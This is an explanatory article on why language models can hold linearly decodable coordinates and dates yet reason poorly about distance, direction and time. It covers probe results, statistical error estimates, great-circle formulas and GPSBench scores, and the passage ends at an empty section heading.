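# Why language models can hold decodable coordinates and dates and still reason poorly about distance, direction and time

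## What does it mean that a place or a date can be decoded from a language model?

A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict how a text continues. It learns a good deal of geography and history in the process, because it can better predict the rest of a sentence about Lisbon or Cleopatra if something inside it separates Portugal from Peru and antiquity from the 1920s. These facts end up spread over billions of numerical settings, and researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what form they take there.

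Since 2023, researchers have reported that they can estimate a town's latitude from a weighted sum of the numbers a language model computes while it processes the town's name. A different weighted sum gives an estimate of the year a historical figure died. Researchers call such quantities decodable. Yet models with decodable coordinates and dates often fail at questions that seem to need nothing else, such as which of two cities lies farther north. These failures may not be odd, because decoding establishes less than the word suggests.

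### Hidden states, probes and scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An unusual place name is usually split into several tokens. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list, mixing in information from the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Much of this research relies on Llama-2, a family of openly available models from Meta. A hidden state in Llama-2 holds 4,096 numbers in the smallest version, which has 7 billion parameters (7b), and 8,192 in the largest (70b).

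None of those numbers carries the label "latitude", so a researcher has to look for it. Suppose she has *n* place names with known coordinates. She runs each name through the model and stores the hidden state from one chosen layer as a row of a table *A*. A second table *Y* lists the true latitudes and longitudes. A linear probe is a set of weights *W* that makes *AW* come close to *Y*, and the usual recipe for finding it, ridge regression, is

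$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^{\top}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}Y$$

The first term is the sum of the squared errors. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise fit chance patterns in its training examples. The researcher tunes the strength of this penalty, λ. She then tests the fitted weights on names she held out and measures how close the estimates are to the true values. The language model does not change, and it never receives the probe's output.

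The score is R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average true value. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The score can fall below zero on names the probe has not seen. R² measures accuracy over a whole list of names, so we need a separate calculation to work out what it implies for a question about two particular places.

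A probe can read a value from a hidden state, but it doesn't show whether the model depends on that value. To find out, researchers use an intervention, in which they change a hidden state while the model runs and check whether the output changes to match. For instance, they might push the hidden state in the direction the probe associates with "north". It also matters whether the model gives a direct answer or first produces written reasoning, also known as chain of thought, which sets out intermediate steps as text. Once the model has written a date down, it can process those tokens again like any other text, while a date that exists only in a hidden state has to reach the answer through the layers.

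### The founding result

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to "extract an actual map of the world" from Llama-2. They built six lists of names with known positions in space or time. The world list came from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and included only places whose articles had at least 5,000 page views over three years. The list of historical figures contained the 350 most famous people to die in each decade between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, as judged by a rough index of fame. The other four lists covered places in the United States; sites in New York City, such as schools and bridges; songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

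The researchers ran each name through the model on its own and saved the hidden state of its last token at every layer. They chose the last token because by then the model has processed the whole name. They fitted one probe per layer and tested each on names outside the training set. The scores below are for Llama-2-70b, at a layer 60% of the way through the network.

| Names | What the probe predicts | Number of names | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe |
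|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Latitude and longitude | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | Latitude and longitude | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | Latitude and longitude | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | Publication date | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

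The nonlinear probe is a small neural network with 256 units that can find patterns a weighted sum would miss. It gained at most 0.015 over the linear probe and did slightly worse on three of the six lists. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them. But a weighted sum may not be the best description of the representation's shape. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits flexible curves and surfaces to hidden states of Llama-2-7b, using the same release dates and US places.

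The linear probe did poorly on New York City, most likely because the model never learned where the sites are. Most of them are obscure, and the nonlinear probe did even worse. The linear probe's low score would not be enough evidence on its own, because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, the structure may not suit a linear readout.

Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Bigger models did better, with the headline score rising from 0.564 in the 7b model to 0.746 in the 70b. Putting a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens there made the scores clearly worse. So the model seems to work out the location as a normal part of processing a name, with or without a question about it, and irrelevant context can interfere.

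### Whose map is it?

The researchers themselves noted that a probe could produce a map even if the model holds none. Suppose the model has only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country: one direction in the hidden state that is active for places in France, another for places in Peru, and so on. A probe could then give the French direction a weight of about 46 for latitude and the Peruvian one about −10, and set weights for longitude in the same way. It would put every French place in the middle of France and every Peruvian place in the middle of Peru, and the result would look much like a world map. All the geometry would come from the probe's training data, and the model would supply only country membership.

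To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark refitted the probe with one country missing from its training data, tested it on places in that country, and repeated this for each country. A probe that had only learned one weight per country would have no weight for the missing one. They measured the result by proximity error, the fraction of all names whose predicted positions fall closer to the true point than the prediction for the right name does. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the 70b model, holding out a country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, holding out a US state raised it from 0.121 to 0.188, and holding out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance. The error of the time probes barely rose. For historical figures, holding out a century raised it from 0.115 to 0.119.

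The held-out countries tended to appear in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. The paper takes this as weak evidence that the probe picks up features the model really has but memorises the conversion from the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude. It does not claim to rule out the yes-or-no account, which is fair, since a model could have a hierarchy of such features (continents, regions, language areas) that cuts across borders. The small loss on held-out centuries is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the training data usually includes the centuries on either side and the probe only has to fill a gap.

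Another check gave a better result. Probes fitted without a given type of place, such as landmarks, still located places of that type, though proximity error on the world list rose from 0.113 to 0.147. The probes therefore use much the same information to locate a lake as a city.

### Where the result stands in 2026

The basic finding has held up. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) fitted probes for the latitude and longitude of cities to 17 open models from five families, with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters, and decoded a linear world map from every one. The dispute is now about how much of the probes' score is due to the model.

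Some of it comes free with the name. "Iowa's Dallas County" contains a state, and plenty of names sound Polish or Japanese. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained predictors on nothing but the spelling of the names, using counts of two- to four-letter fragments and no language model at all. These reached an R² of 0.61 on world places, 0.46 on US places and 0.60 on historical figures. Garg treats that figure as a floor and asks what fraction of the remaining distance to 1 the probe covers:

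$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

For world places, spelling alone scores 0.61 and Llama-2-70b scores 0.91, so the model closes (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 0.77, of the gap between spelling and a perfect score. The share is 0.75 for US places, so the model adds a great deal beyond spelling on both lists. For historical figures it is 0.58. For New York City, spelling alone scores 0.33, with a margin of error from 0.29 to 0.37. The 70b model's 0.36 is within that margin, so the New York result is not evidence that these models encode a map of the city.

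Most of the rest may come from which words occur near each other. Text about places in one country shares a language, a currency and a set of politicians. The newsletter post *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* notes that word vectors from a decade before Llama-2 already supported sums like Paris − France + Italy ≈ Rome, and it lists earlier work that predicted coordinates from much simpler models. The most thorough test of the idea is by Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*. He reran the Llama-2-7b probes and got nearly the published scores, 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death. Then he replaced the hidden states with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers computed from the words that occur near each word. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. These reached 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death.

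A stronger version gave each Wikipedia article its own static vector, so that "Paris" the city and "Paris" the Trojan prince no longer shared one. Probes on these vectors scored 0.79 for both coordinates, against 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2-7b on the same places. For year of death, they scored 0.80 against 0.82. The comparison somewhat favors the static vectors, because each is already matched to the right entity, which the language model has to infer, and because they were trained on Wikipedia, where the lists of names come from.

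Barenholtz scored a baseline that uses no language model and predicts the average coordinates of each place's country. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama-2 probe. A probe could therefore reach an R² of 0.9 on world places even if the model encoded only each place's country, a possibility Gurnee and Tegmark raised. Within countries, the correlation between the positions decoded from Llama-2-7b and the true ones was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Among people who died in the same century, the correlation between decoded and true year of death was 0.12. The median error was 95 years, over a range of nearly 2,800.

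The hidden states hold more than country labels. Barenholtz also removed from them everything that a linear formula could predict from the country. R² fell to 0.01 or less, as expected, but a new probe trained on what remained still ordered places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. A probe trained for overall accuracy mostly misses this finer signal. Static vectors account for some of it but leave most of it unexplained. The largest model in the study was the 7b, and a larger one may well hold more fine detail.

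When he held out whole continents instead of countries, the probes failed. R² for Llama-2-7b fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and when the Americas were held out, the typical longitude error there was about 150 degrees. This is a severe test, because a probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate how far west the scale runs. Still, the failure fits the view that the probe, rather than the model, supplies the conversion into degrees.

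A method with almost no training gives similar evidence. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, worked with embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. They took two pairs of places from opposite ends of the globe, subtracted one side from the other to get an axis, and placed other locations along it. These positions correlated with true latitude at 0.80 and with true longitude at 0.94. Four places give a method little opportunity to memorise a world map, though these were mostly famous landmarks and the researchers chose the extremes deliberately. For time, they built the axis from several years of news articles. It ordered days well between the example dates but badly outside them, so they describe it as a local ordering and not an absolute scale.

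### Decodable, stated, reasoned with

Many people are surprised that Milan (about 45.5 degrees north) is farther north than Toronto (about 43.7). Three claims about a language model and these two cities are easy to confuse.

To say that the latitudes of two places are decodable means that a probe can roughly recover them from the hidden states of the places' names. The probe learned which combination of the hidden state's 4,096 numbers to use by training on thousands of correct latitudes, but the model has no such list to learn from. Its later layers may not use that combination at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step ever uses. Gurnee and Tegmark raised the same concern about their own probes, then looked for signs of use by altering single neurons,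 which provides a different kind of evidence from decoding.

Being able to decode latitudes from a model does not guarantee that the model can state them when asked, either. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes probes that recovered the correct result of a sum more than 90% of the time, including cases in which the model went on to output a wrong one. According to the paper, the most plausible explanation is that the probe cleans up partial and noisy information about the result that the model's own output stage fails to decode fully.

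A correct statement also doesn't show that the rest of the model uses the same value. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) measures which year a model treats as the present in two ways, by asking for the year and by inferring it from the verb tenses the model prefers. When a prompt set a new year, the model's stated year changed to match in 94.6% of cases across 351 target years, but the year implied by its verb tenses did so in only 1.7%. The two depend on different mechanisms, and anyone who checked only the stated year would have concluded that the update had worked. Similarly, a model might produce "43.7" after "the latitude of Toronto is" because those digits followed those words in its training text, with no connection to the direction that a probe finds.

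The remaining claim is that the model can reason with the latitudes, here by comparing them and naming Milan. For that, both values must reach the same point in the network in a form the next step can use, and the model must have learned that step. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports partial evidence of this in spatial reasoning tasks. Probes could decode the relevant spatial variables from the middle layers with R² up to 0.37–0.40, and altering the activations there shifted the output, so the model made some use of the variables. But decodability dropped sharply in the final layers, and the paper describes the variables as "weakly integrated into decision-making".

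A right answer doesn't prove reasoning, because the sentence "Milan is farther north than Toronto" may have appeared in the training text. A wrong answer could mean that the model failed to combine the two latitudes, or that the latitudes were too imprecise to settle the question. Milan and Toronto are less than two degrees of latitude apart, and the typical latitude error in Barenholtz's probes of Llama-2-7b is about three degrees.

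## How much could be worked out from the decoded values?

Whether a decoded value is accurate enough depends on the question. An error of three degrees in latitude could make Toronto appear farther north than Milan, but it would barely change an estimate of the distance from London to Tokyo. We can compare a model with an imaginary calculator that receives only the probe's estimates and makes no mistakes of its own. If the model does about as well as the calculator, imprecise values could explain its errors, but if it does much worse, something else must be going wrong.

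### From R² to a typical error

In the formula for R², dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the number of names turns the top into the mean squared error and the bottom into the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation σ<sub>y</sub>. Rearranging gives

$$\text{typical error} = \sigma_y \sqrt{1 - R^2}$$

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, and σ<sub>y</sub> measures how spread out the true values are. The relation holds whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as R² and σ<sub>y</sub> are computed over the same names. *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (Meyer, 2009) gives the counterpart for two normally distributed quantities with correlation ρ: knowing one reduces the variance of the other to 1 − ρ² times its original value.

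The typical error in a decoded value, as a fraction of the standard deviation of the true values, is the square root of 1 − R². An R² of 0.91 leaves only 9% of the variance unexplained, but the typical error is still 30% of the standard deviation. Even at an R² of 0.99, it is 10%.

If the latitudes on a list of world places have a standard deviation of 20 degrees and a probe predicts them with an R² of 0.91, the typical error is 20 × √(1 − 0.91), or 6 degrees. At 111 km per degree, this is about 670 km. Longitudes vary more. With a standard deviation of 70 degrees and the same R², the typical error is 21 degrees, which is about 2,300 km at the equator and 1,500 km at 50 degrees north, where the meridians are closer together.

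These spreads are only illustrative, and the root-mean-square (RMS) error gives large misses extra weight. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the median error is about two thirds of the RMS error, so an RMS error of 6 degrees means a median error of about 4.

*There is a globe in your LLM*, a short LessWrong post by jacob_drori (2024), reports the error as a distance. He used Gurnee and Tegmark's world list with a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. From the hidden states of each name's last token, 70% of the way through the network, his probes predicted the place's three-dimensional position on a globe instead of its latitude and longitude. On the 20% of names he held out, the predicted and true points were on average 535 miles (about 860 km) apart, roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin. This is the straight-line distance through the Earth, which at this range is less than 1 km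 shorter than the distance along the surface.

The average error of 860 km is about half of the roughly 1,640 km that the illustrative case implies at 50 degrees north with both errors combined. Part of the difference is that an average gives less weight to large misses than a root-mean-square does. The post also left out about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model could not identify their country, so the error for the full list is probably larger.

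The list of historical figures has at most 350 people per decade, so its 37,539 names fill at least 107 decades. Even if those decades were consecutive and full, the standard deviation of the dates would be about 310 years. With the 70b model's R² of 0.835, the typical error is then at least √(1 − 0.835) × 310, or about 126 years. The list goes back to 1000 BC, so the real spread and error are larger.

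The same calculation gives much smaller errors for the other lists of dates, because they cover much shorter periods.

| Names | R² (Llama-2-70b) | Spread of the true values | Typical error | Random pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 0.835 | at least 310 years | at least 126 years | 87% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | about 20 years | about 7 years | 89% |
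| News headlines | 0.746 | about 3 years | about 1.5 years | 83% |

The spreads for the last two rows assume that the dates are evenly distributed over their periods, and the final column uses a formula derived below. Headlines have the worst R² but by far the smallest error. The model dates headlines less precisely than people relative to the length of each period, but more precisely in years, which the R² scores alone don't show.

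Distances have a similar problem. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a 500 km error is far more serious for a city on the US East Coast than for one in Siberia, because the East Coast city could be confused with many more places, so they also reported proximity error.

### Putting two names in order

The calculator can compare two people or two places chosen at random to work out who died later or which place is farther north. It subtracts one estimate from the other and gets the order right if the difference has the same sign as the true difference.

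Assume that the true values and the estimates follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and that the two names are independent draws. The true difference and the estimated difference then also follow a joint normal distribution, with averages of zero and the same correlation ρ. For such a pair of quantities, Meyer gives the probability that both fall below their averages as

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{2\pi}$$

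a result that he traces to Stieltjes in 1889. By symmetry, both fall above their averages with the same probability. Adding the two cases, and using the square root of R² for ρ, gives

$$P(\text{right order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(\sqrt{R^2})}{\pi}$$

With an R² of 0, the calculator gets 50% of random pairs right, the same as chance. It gets 75% right with an R² of 0.5, about 85% with 0.8, and about 90% with 0.91. It needs an R² of about 0.999 to get 99% right.

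The R² has to come from held-out names. √R² can be slightly lower than the true correlation ρ, but never higher. For example, if a probe's estimates are all 50 years too late, R² falls but their order and their correlation with the true dates don't change.

The normal distribution is a bigger assumption, because places cluster on certain continents and the historical figures cluster in recent centuries. The formula is therefore a rough guide for these lists, and anyone with the probe's estimates can count the correctly ordered pairs directly.

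Some evidence suggests that probes can recover order even when they can't recover exact values. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes to a compressed version of the hidden states that kept only the few directions along which the states vary most. As they added directions, the rank correlation, which depends only on order, rose much faster than R². They take this as further evidence that the model holds the arrangement and the probe supplies the conversion into degrees or years. Similarly, when they held out one type of creative work, such as books, the probe dated those works much less accurately, but the rank correlation stayed high. A model that only has to say which came first may therefore need less information than a probe that has to predict the year.

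### Close pairs are harder

A random pair is often an easy pair, such as Cleopatra and Carl Sagan. For a particular pair, what matters is the size of the true gap *d* compared with the typical error σ. If the errors on the two names are independent and normally distributed, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of σ√2, and so

$$P(\text{right order}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

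Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The table shows this for an error of 20 years and for an error of 126 years, the minimum for the historical figures.

| True gap | Typical error of 20 years | Typical error of 126 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 64% | 52% |
| 50 years | 96% | 61% |
| 100 years | over 99.9% | 71% |
| 300 years | over 99.9% | 95% |

With an error of 126 years, the calculator would get 87% of random pairs right but do barely better than chance on two people who died ten years apart. The probes predict the year of death, so a question about who was born first adds the difference between the two lifespans to the error.

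Milan is about 1.8 degrees farther north than Toronto. With a typical error of 6 degrees, the calculator would put pairs this close in the right order about 58% of the time, and with an error of 3 degrees, about 66%. Reaching 95% would require an error of less than 0.8 degrees, or about 90 km.

Pairs within a single country or century are hard for the same reason. Barenholtz's correlations from the previous section can be used as ρ in the arcsine formula. Within countries, his correlation of 0.35 between decoded and true latitude would put about 61% of pairs in the right order, and 0.23 for longitude would put about 57%. For people who died in the same century, a correlation of 0.12 would give about 54%. His later probes, trained after he had removed everything that the country predicts, would get about 68% for each coordinate, which is still too low for reliable answers.

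If the errors are not independent, the formula can underestimate or overestimate the calculator's accuracy. If a probe puts all of Peru five degrees too far north, the error cancels out when the calculator compares two Peruvian cities, so the formula underestimates its accuracy. But if the probe puts every French place in the middle of France, as in the yes-or-no account of the map, then Lille and Marseille have the same estimated latitude. Their errors point in opposite directions, and the calculator can only guess, although the cities are more than seven degrees apart. A single error figure for the whole list does not distinguish these cases.

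### Distance and direction

Ordering two places by latitude takes only a subtraction, which a weighted sum can do by giving one latitude a positive weight and the other a negative weight. A weighted sum can't compute distance, because the effect of moving one place depends on where the other is. If Paris moved north, it would get closer to London and farther from Madrid, so no fixed weight on its latitude would work for both distances.

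The standard formula for the great-circle distance, the shortest route along the Earth's surface, is

$$a = \sin^2\left(\frac{\varphi_2 - \varphi_1}{2}\right) + \cos\varphi_1 \cos\varphi_2 \sin^2\left(\frac{\lambda_2 - \lambda_1}{2}\right), \qquad d = 2R \arcsin\sqrt{a}$$

where φ is latitude, λ is longitude and *R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. The cosines are there because a degree of longitude covers less ground the farther a place is from the equator. The bearing, meaning the compass direction at the start of the route, is

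$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}\big(\sin(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\cos\varphi_2,\ \cos\varphi_1 \sin\varphi_2 - \sin\varphi_1 \cos\varphi_2 \cos(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\big)$$

The function atan2 turns an eastward and a northward component into an angle, using their signs to find the correct quarter of the compass. North is 0 degrees and east is 90.

London is at 51.51 degrees north and 0.13 degrees west, and Paris is at 48.86 north and 2.35 east. The latitudes differ by 2.65 degrees and the longitudes by 2.48. In the haversine formula, the first term of *a* is sin²(1.325°), or 0.000535, and the second is 0.622 × 0.658 × sin²(1.24°), or 0.000192. Their sum is 0.000726, so the distance is 12,742 × arcsin(0.02695), or 343 km. For the bearing, the eastward component is 0.0285 and the northward component is −0.0458, which gives 148 degrees, roughly south-east.

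Now suppose that everything is right except the latitude of Paris.

| Decoded latitude of Paris | Distance from London | Bearing from London |
|---|---|---|
| 48.86 (correct) | 343 km | 148° |
| 49.86 (1 degree too far north) | 253 km | 135° |
| 51.86 (3 degrees too far north) | 175 km | 76° |

Placing Paris three degrees of latitude too far north halves its distance from London and puts it slightly north of east from there. The same error for Tokyo (35.68 north, 139.69 east) reduces its distance from London by only about 3%, from 9,560 km to 9,250 km, and changes the bearing by about one degree.

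Random errors also tend to make nearby places look farther apart. If each place's position is off by a typical distance *s* in a random direction, and the two errors are independent, the decoded distance is typically about √(*d*² + 2*s*²), where *d* is the true distance. With the 860 km from the globe post as *s*, London and Paris would appear around 1,260 km apart instead of 343 km. A model probably locates famous cities like these much better than an average place. But for ordinary towns a few hundred kilometres apart, the decoded positions would be nearly useless for estimating distance.

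Precise coordinates would still not be enough without the right formula. Someone might treat the Earth's surface as flat, scale the difference in longitude by the cosine of the average latitude and apply Pythagoras. This works well for London and Paris, where it gives 343 km again, but for London and Tokyo it gives 11,400 km, which is 19% too long. The direction is even further off. Tokyo is 16 degrees farther south than London and 140 degrees farther east, so this method gives a bearing of about 99 degrees, just south of east. The shortest route starts at 32 degrees, between north and north-east, so the error is 67 degrees.

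Bearing also takes more steps to work out than distance, and models can score much lower on it. In *GPSBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about GPS coordinates, Mistral-Large scores 87.2% on distance and 56.7% on bearing.

How hard distance is also depends on which coordinates the model holds. jacob_drori chose three-dimensional coordinates because a globe is sometimes more useful than an atlas for thinking about distances. With positions *x*, *y* and *z* on a globe, the straight-line distance is

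$$D = \sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2 + (y_1-y_2)^2 + (z_1-z_2)^2}$$

Calculating the straight-line distance *D* between two places from their three-dimensional coordinates needs no sines or cosines. The formula *d* = 2*R* arcsin(*D*/2*R*), where *R* is the Earth's radius, then converts it to the distance along the surface. The two distances are nearly equal for places close together, but London and Tokyo are about 8,690 km apart through the Earth and 9,560 km apart along the surface. These coordinates help less with bearing, because the direction of north changes from place to place on a globe. The model would have to work out north at the starting point before it could measure an angle from it.

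The post was about whether models use a globe representation, but it tested only whether a probe could decode one. A commenter argued that such a representation could be used to infer distances between places that never appear together in the training text. The formulas show that this is possible in principle, at least over long distances. They don't show that a model does it, because the network would still have to compute the squares and the square root.

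### Dates need exact values

Adding days to a date is simpler than spherical trigonometry, but any error makes the answer wrong. Of the 45 days after 20 January, 11 fall in January, which leaves 34. In 2024, February has 29 days, so the 45th day is 5 March, but in 2023 February has 28 days, so it is 6 March. The calculation needs the exact starting day, the length of each month it passes through, and the leap-year rule, under which years divisible by 4 are leap years except for century years not divisible by 400.

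An R² that would be excellent for geography can be far too low for finding an exact date. Suppose a probe predicts the day of the year, from 1 to 365, with an R² of 0.99. The days have a standard deviation of about 105, so the typical error is about 10.5 days. Rounding the estimate to the nearest whole day would give the right day about 4% of the time. Getting the exact day 95% of the time would take an R² of about 0.999994.

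Decoding the month and the day of the month is easier with separate probes, because each covers a smaller range. With an R² of 0.99, rounding gives the right month about 85% of the time but the right day only about 42%. Getting the day right 95% of the time requires an R² of about 0.9992. These figures assume normally distributed errors. They suggest that the difference between 0.99 and 0.999, though it looks small in a table of probe scores, could matter a great deal for date arithmetic.

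However, when a date is written in the prompt, its digits are there as tokens, and later layers can still draw on information from them. An imprecise probe estimate then means that the date is not laid out neatly along a line in the hidden state that the probe reads. The model could still have the exact day in some other form, for example as 31 separate features, one for each possible day. When the model recalls a date instead, nothing in the prompt supplies the missing precision.

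### Which errors imprecise values can explain

If imprecision is the problem, a model should do little better than chance on near ties and improve steadily as the gap in latitude widens. Oslo is about 18 degrees farther north than Rome, and with a typical error of 6 degrees the calculator would get pairs that far apart right about 98% of the time. A model that fails on these pairs as often as on close ones like Milan and Toronto has some other problem. Testing this takes many pairs, sorted by gap. A single wrong answer isn't enough, and neither is repeating the question, because the error in a decoded latitude may be the same every time.

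Imprecise values also don't easily explain contradictory answers, because two fixed values have only one order, however wrong they are. If a model names Milan both when asked which of two cities is farther north and when asked which is farther south, its answers can't both come from comparing the same two latitudes. Either the wording of the question changed the values, or the model did not compare them.

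Imprecise coordinates explain large relative errors in distance and direction between nearby places, but they don't explain an answer of 11,400 km from London to Tokyo, or an initial bearing just south of east for that route. Consistently overestimating long distances or giving flat-map directions suggests that the model uses the wrong method. Answers that are right only for famous pairs of places suggest that it has memorised the distances from text.

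For dates in the prompt, the pattern of errors can help show why the model's answers are wrong. A noisy estimate of the starting day would scatter the answers on both sides of the correct date, whatever the month. A model that ignores leap years would answer 6 March in both 2023 and 2024, and would make mistakes only when the interval crosses the end of February in a leap year. A more accurate decoded date would not fix those mistakes.

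A model can do better than the decoded values allow, though. Gurnee and Tegmark's description of trained probes as an approximate upper bound on how far a model represents these quantities seems too strong, because Barenholtz's second set of probes found an order within countries that the ordinary probes mostly missed. A model may also correctly give 1519 as the year Leonardo da Vinci died, while the probe's estimate is off by a century. If a model orders more than 87% of random pairs of historical figures correctly, it must be using something more precise than the probe's estimates, such as an exact year stored in another form. If it scores 60%, the probe's results show that better information was available, and the missing step is as simple as a subtraction.

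## How well do models answer questions about distance and direction?

A model asked how far London is from Tokyo has to recall where the two cities are and then calculate the distance from their coordinates. Researchers can remove the recall step by putting the coordinates in the prompt. The strongest models they have tested this way get distance and bearing right almost every time. When the prompt contains only place names, scores are often much lower, and it's harder to tell what went wrong.

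### Coordinates in the prompt

*GPSBench* has 57,800 questions, 3,400 for each of 17 tasks, with 30% of each task reserved for testing. The questions draw on 18,196 cities and towns from GeoNames, a public database of places. *GPSBench* tests 14 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba, without access to maps, code or other tools.

The tasks fall into two tracks. In the Pure GPS track, the prompt contains coordinates and the model only has to calculate with them. In the Applied track, the model also needs to know about real places. The table gives the average and best scores among the 14 models.

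| Task | What the prompt supplies | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pure GPS track** | | | |
| Smallest box around several points | Coordinates | 97.6% | 100% |
| Distance | Coordinates | 90.6% | 99.9% |
| Converting between coordinate formats | Coordinates | 88.3% | 90.4% |
| Bearing | Coordinates | 77.6% | 99.9% |
| North, south, east or west | Coordinates | 53.6% | 70.8% |
| Simplifying a route | Coordinates | 42.2% | 96.3% |
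| Converting to map projections | Coordinates | 39.3% | 90.8% |
| Point partway along a route | Coordinates | 16.1% | 71.4% |
| Area of a polygon | Coordinates | 11.0% | 53.9% |
| **Applied track** | | | |
| Choosing between places with the same name | Coordinates and options | 99.5% | 100% |
| Whether a city lies on a route | Names | 86.4% | 91.7% |
| Finding the geographic outlier | Names | 75.4% | 95.4% |
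| Grouping cities, for example by continent | Names | 74.5% | 99.7% |
| Type of terrain | Coordinates | 62.8% | 72.6% |
| Nearest of four cities | Names, sometimes with coordinates | 59.3% | 89.6% |
| North, south, east or west | Names | 51.8% | 87.2% |
| Naming the city at a point | Coordinates | 7.3% | 23.0% |

One distance question gives the coordinates of Djenné in Mali and Parbhani in India, which are 8,610.5 km apart. The developers calculated the correct answers with the great-circle and bearing formulas from the previous section.

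The paper describes two ways of scoring the models' answers. The main text defines a numerical score as 100% minus the average percentage error. Under the tolerance rule in an appendix, a distance is right if it is within 5% or 5 km of the true value, whichever is larger, and a bearing is right if within 5 degrees. A model that was 10% off on every long distance would score 90% under the percentage rule and 0% under the tolerance rule.

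A percentage error makes little sense for a bearing, since 5 degrees is 50% of a bearing of 10 degrees but only 1.4% of a bearing of 350. The developers attribute high bearing scores partly to the 5-degree tolerance, so they probably used it to score bearings. The rule for distance is less clear. The average distance score over models is 90.6%, but the scores broken down by region are all between 74.6% and 83.3%, so the two sets of figures probably use different rules.

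GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on both distance and bearing, and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 99.9% and 99.2%. These models must be using something close to the spherical formulas, because the cities come from all over the world and the flat-map shortcut fails badly on long routes. Smaller models did worse, especially on bearing. Qwen3-8B, the weakest, scored 68.2% on distance and 45.1% on bearing.

The developers' instructions allowed models to show their calculations before giving a final answer, so these scores don't measure how well models answer directly. The developers didn't prompt the models to reason step by step, and they turned built-in reasoning down or off for most of them. GPT-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning, scored 99.1% on distance and 97.5% on bearing, but it may have needed to write out the intermediate values to do so.

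### Are models better at geography than at geometry?

The developers' main finding is that models are generally more reliable at real-world geography than at geometric computation. Models averaged 67.7% on the Applied track and 57.8% on the Pure GPS track, and 12 of the 14 did better on the Applied track. The exceptions were GPT-5.1, which scored 84.4% on Pure GPS and 72.0% on Applied, and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which scored 76.7% and 71.7%.

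This finding depends heavily on which tasks are in each track. The Pure GPS average includes polygon areas and points partway along a route, which require long calculations and have strict tolerances. In one example, GPT-4.1 had to find the midpoint of a route of some 4,200 km between a Chicago neighbourhood and a town in Venezuela. Its answer was about 8 km off and counted as wrong because the tolerance was a hundredth of a degree.

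Some of the Applied tasks, however, require very little geographic knowledge. A model can tell which of four towns called Springfield lies at a given point if it knows roughly which region the coordinates are in. To ask whether a city lies on a route, the developers picked three cities from around the world. The third is rarely near the path between the other two, so a model that always answered "no" would probably score well.

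When the prompt included coordinates, models averaged 90.6% on distance and 77.6% on bearing. They averaged only 51.8% when they had to give the direction between two named cities.

The benchmark's developers trained Qwen3-30B on 34,680 of its questions, but this did not help much with distance or direction. The model's score on polygon areas rose from 0% to 25.9%, but its score fell from 90.5% to 78.2% on bearing and from 42.5% to 22.9%, about chance, on directions between named cities.

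### Directions between named places

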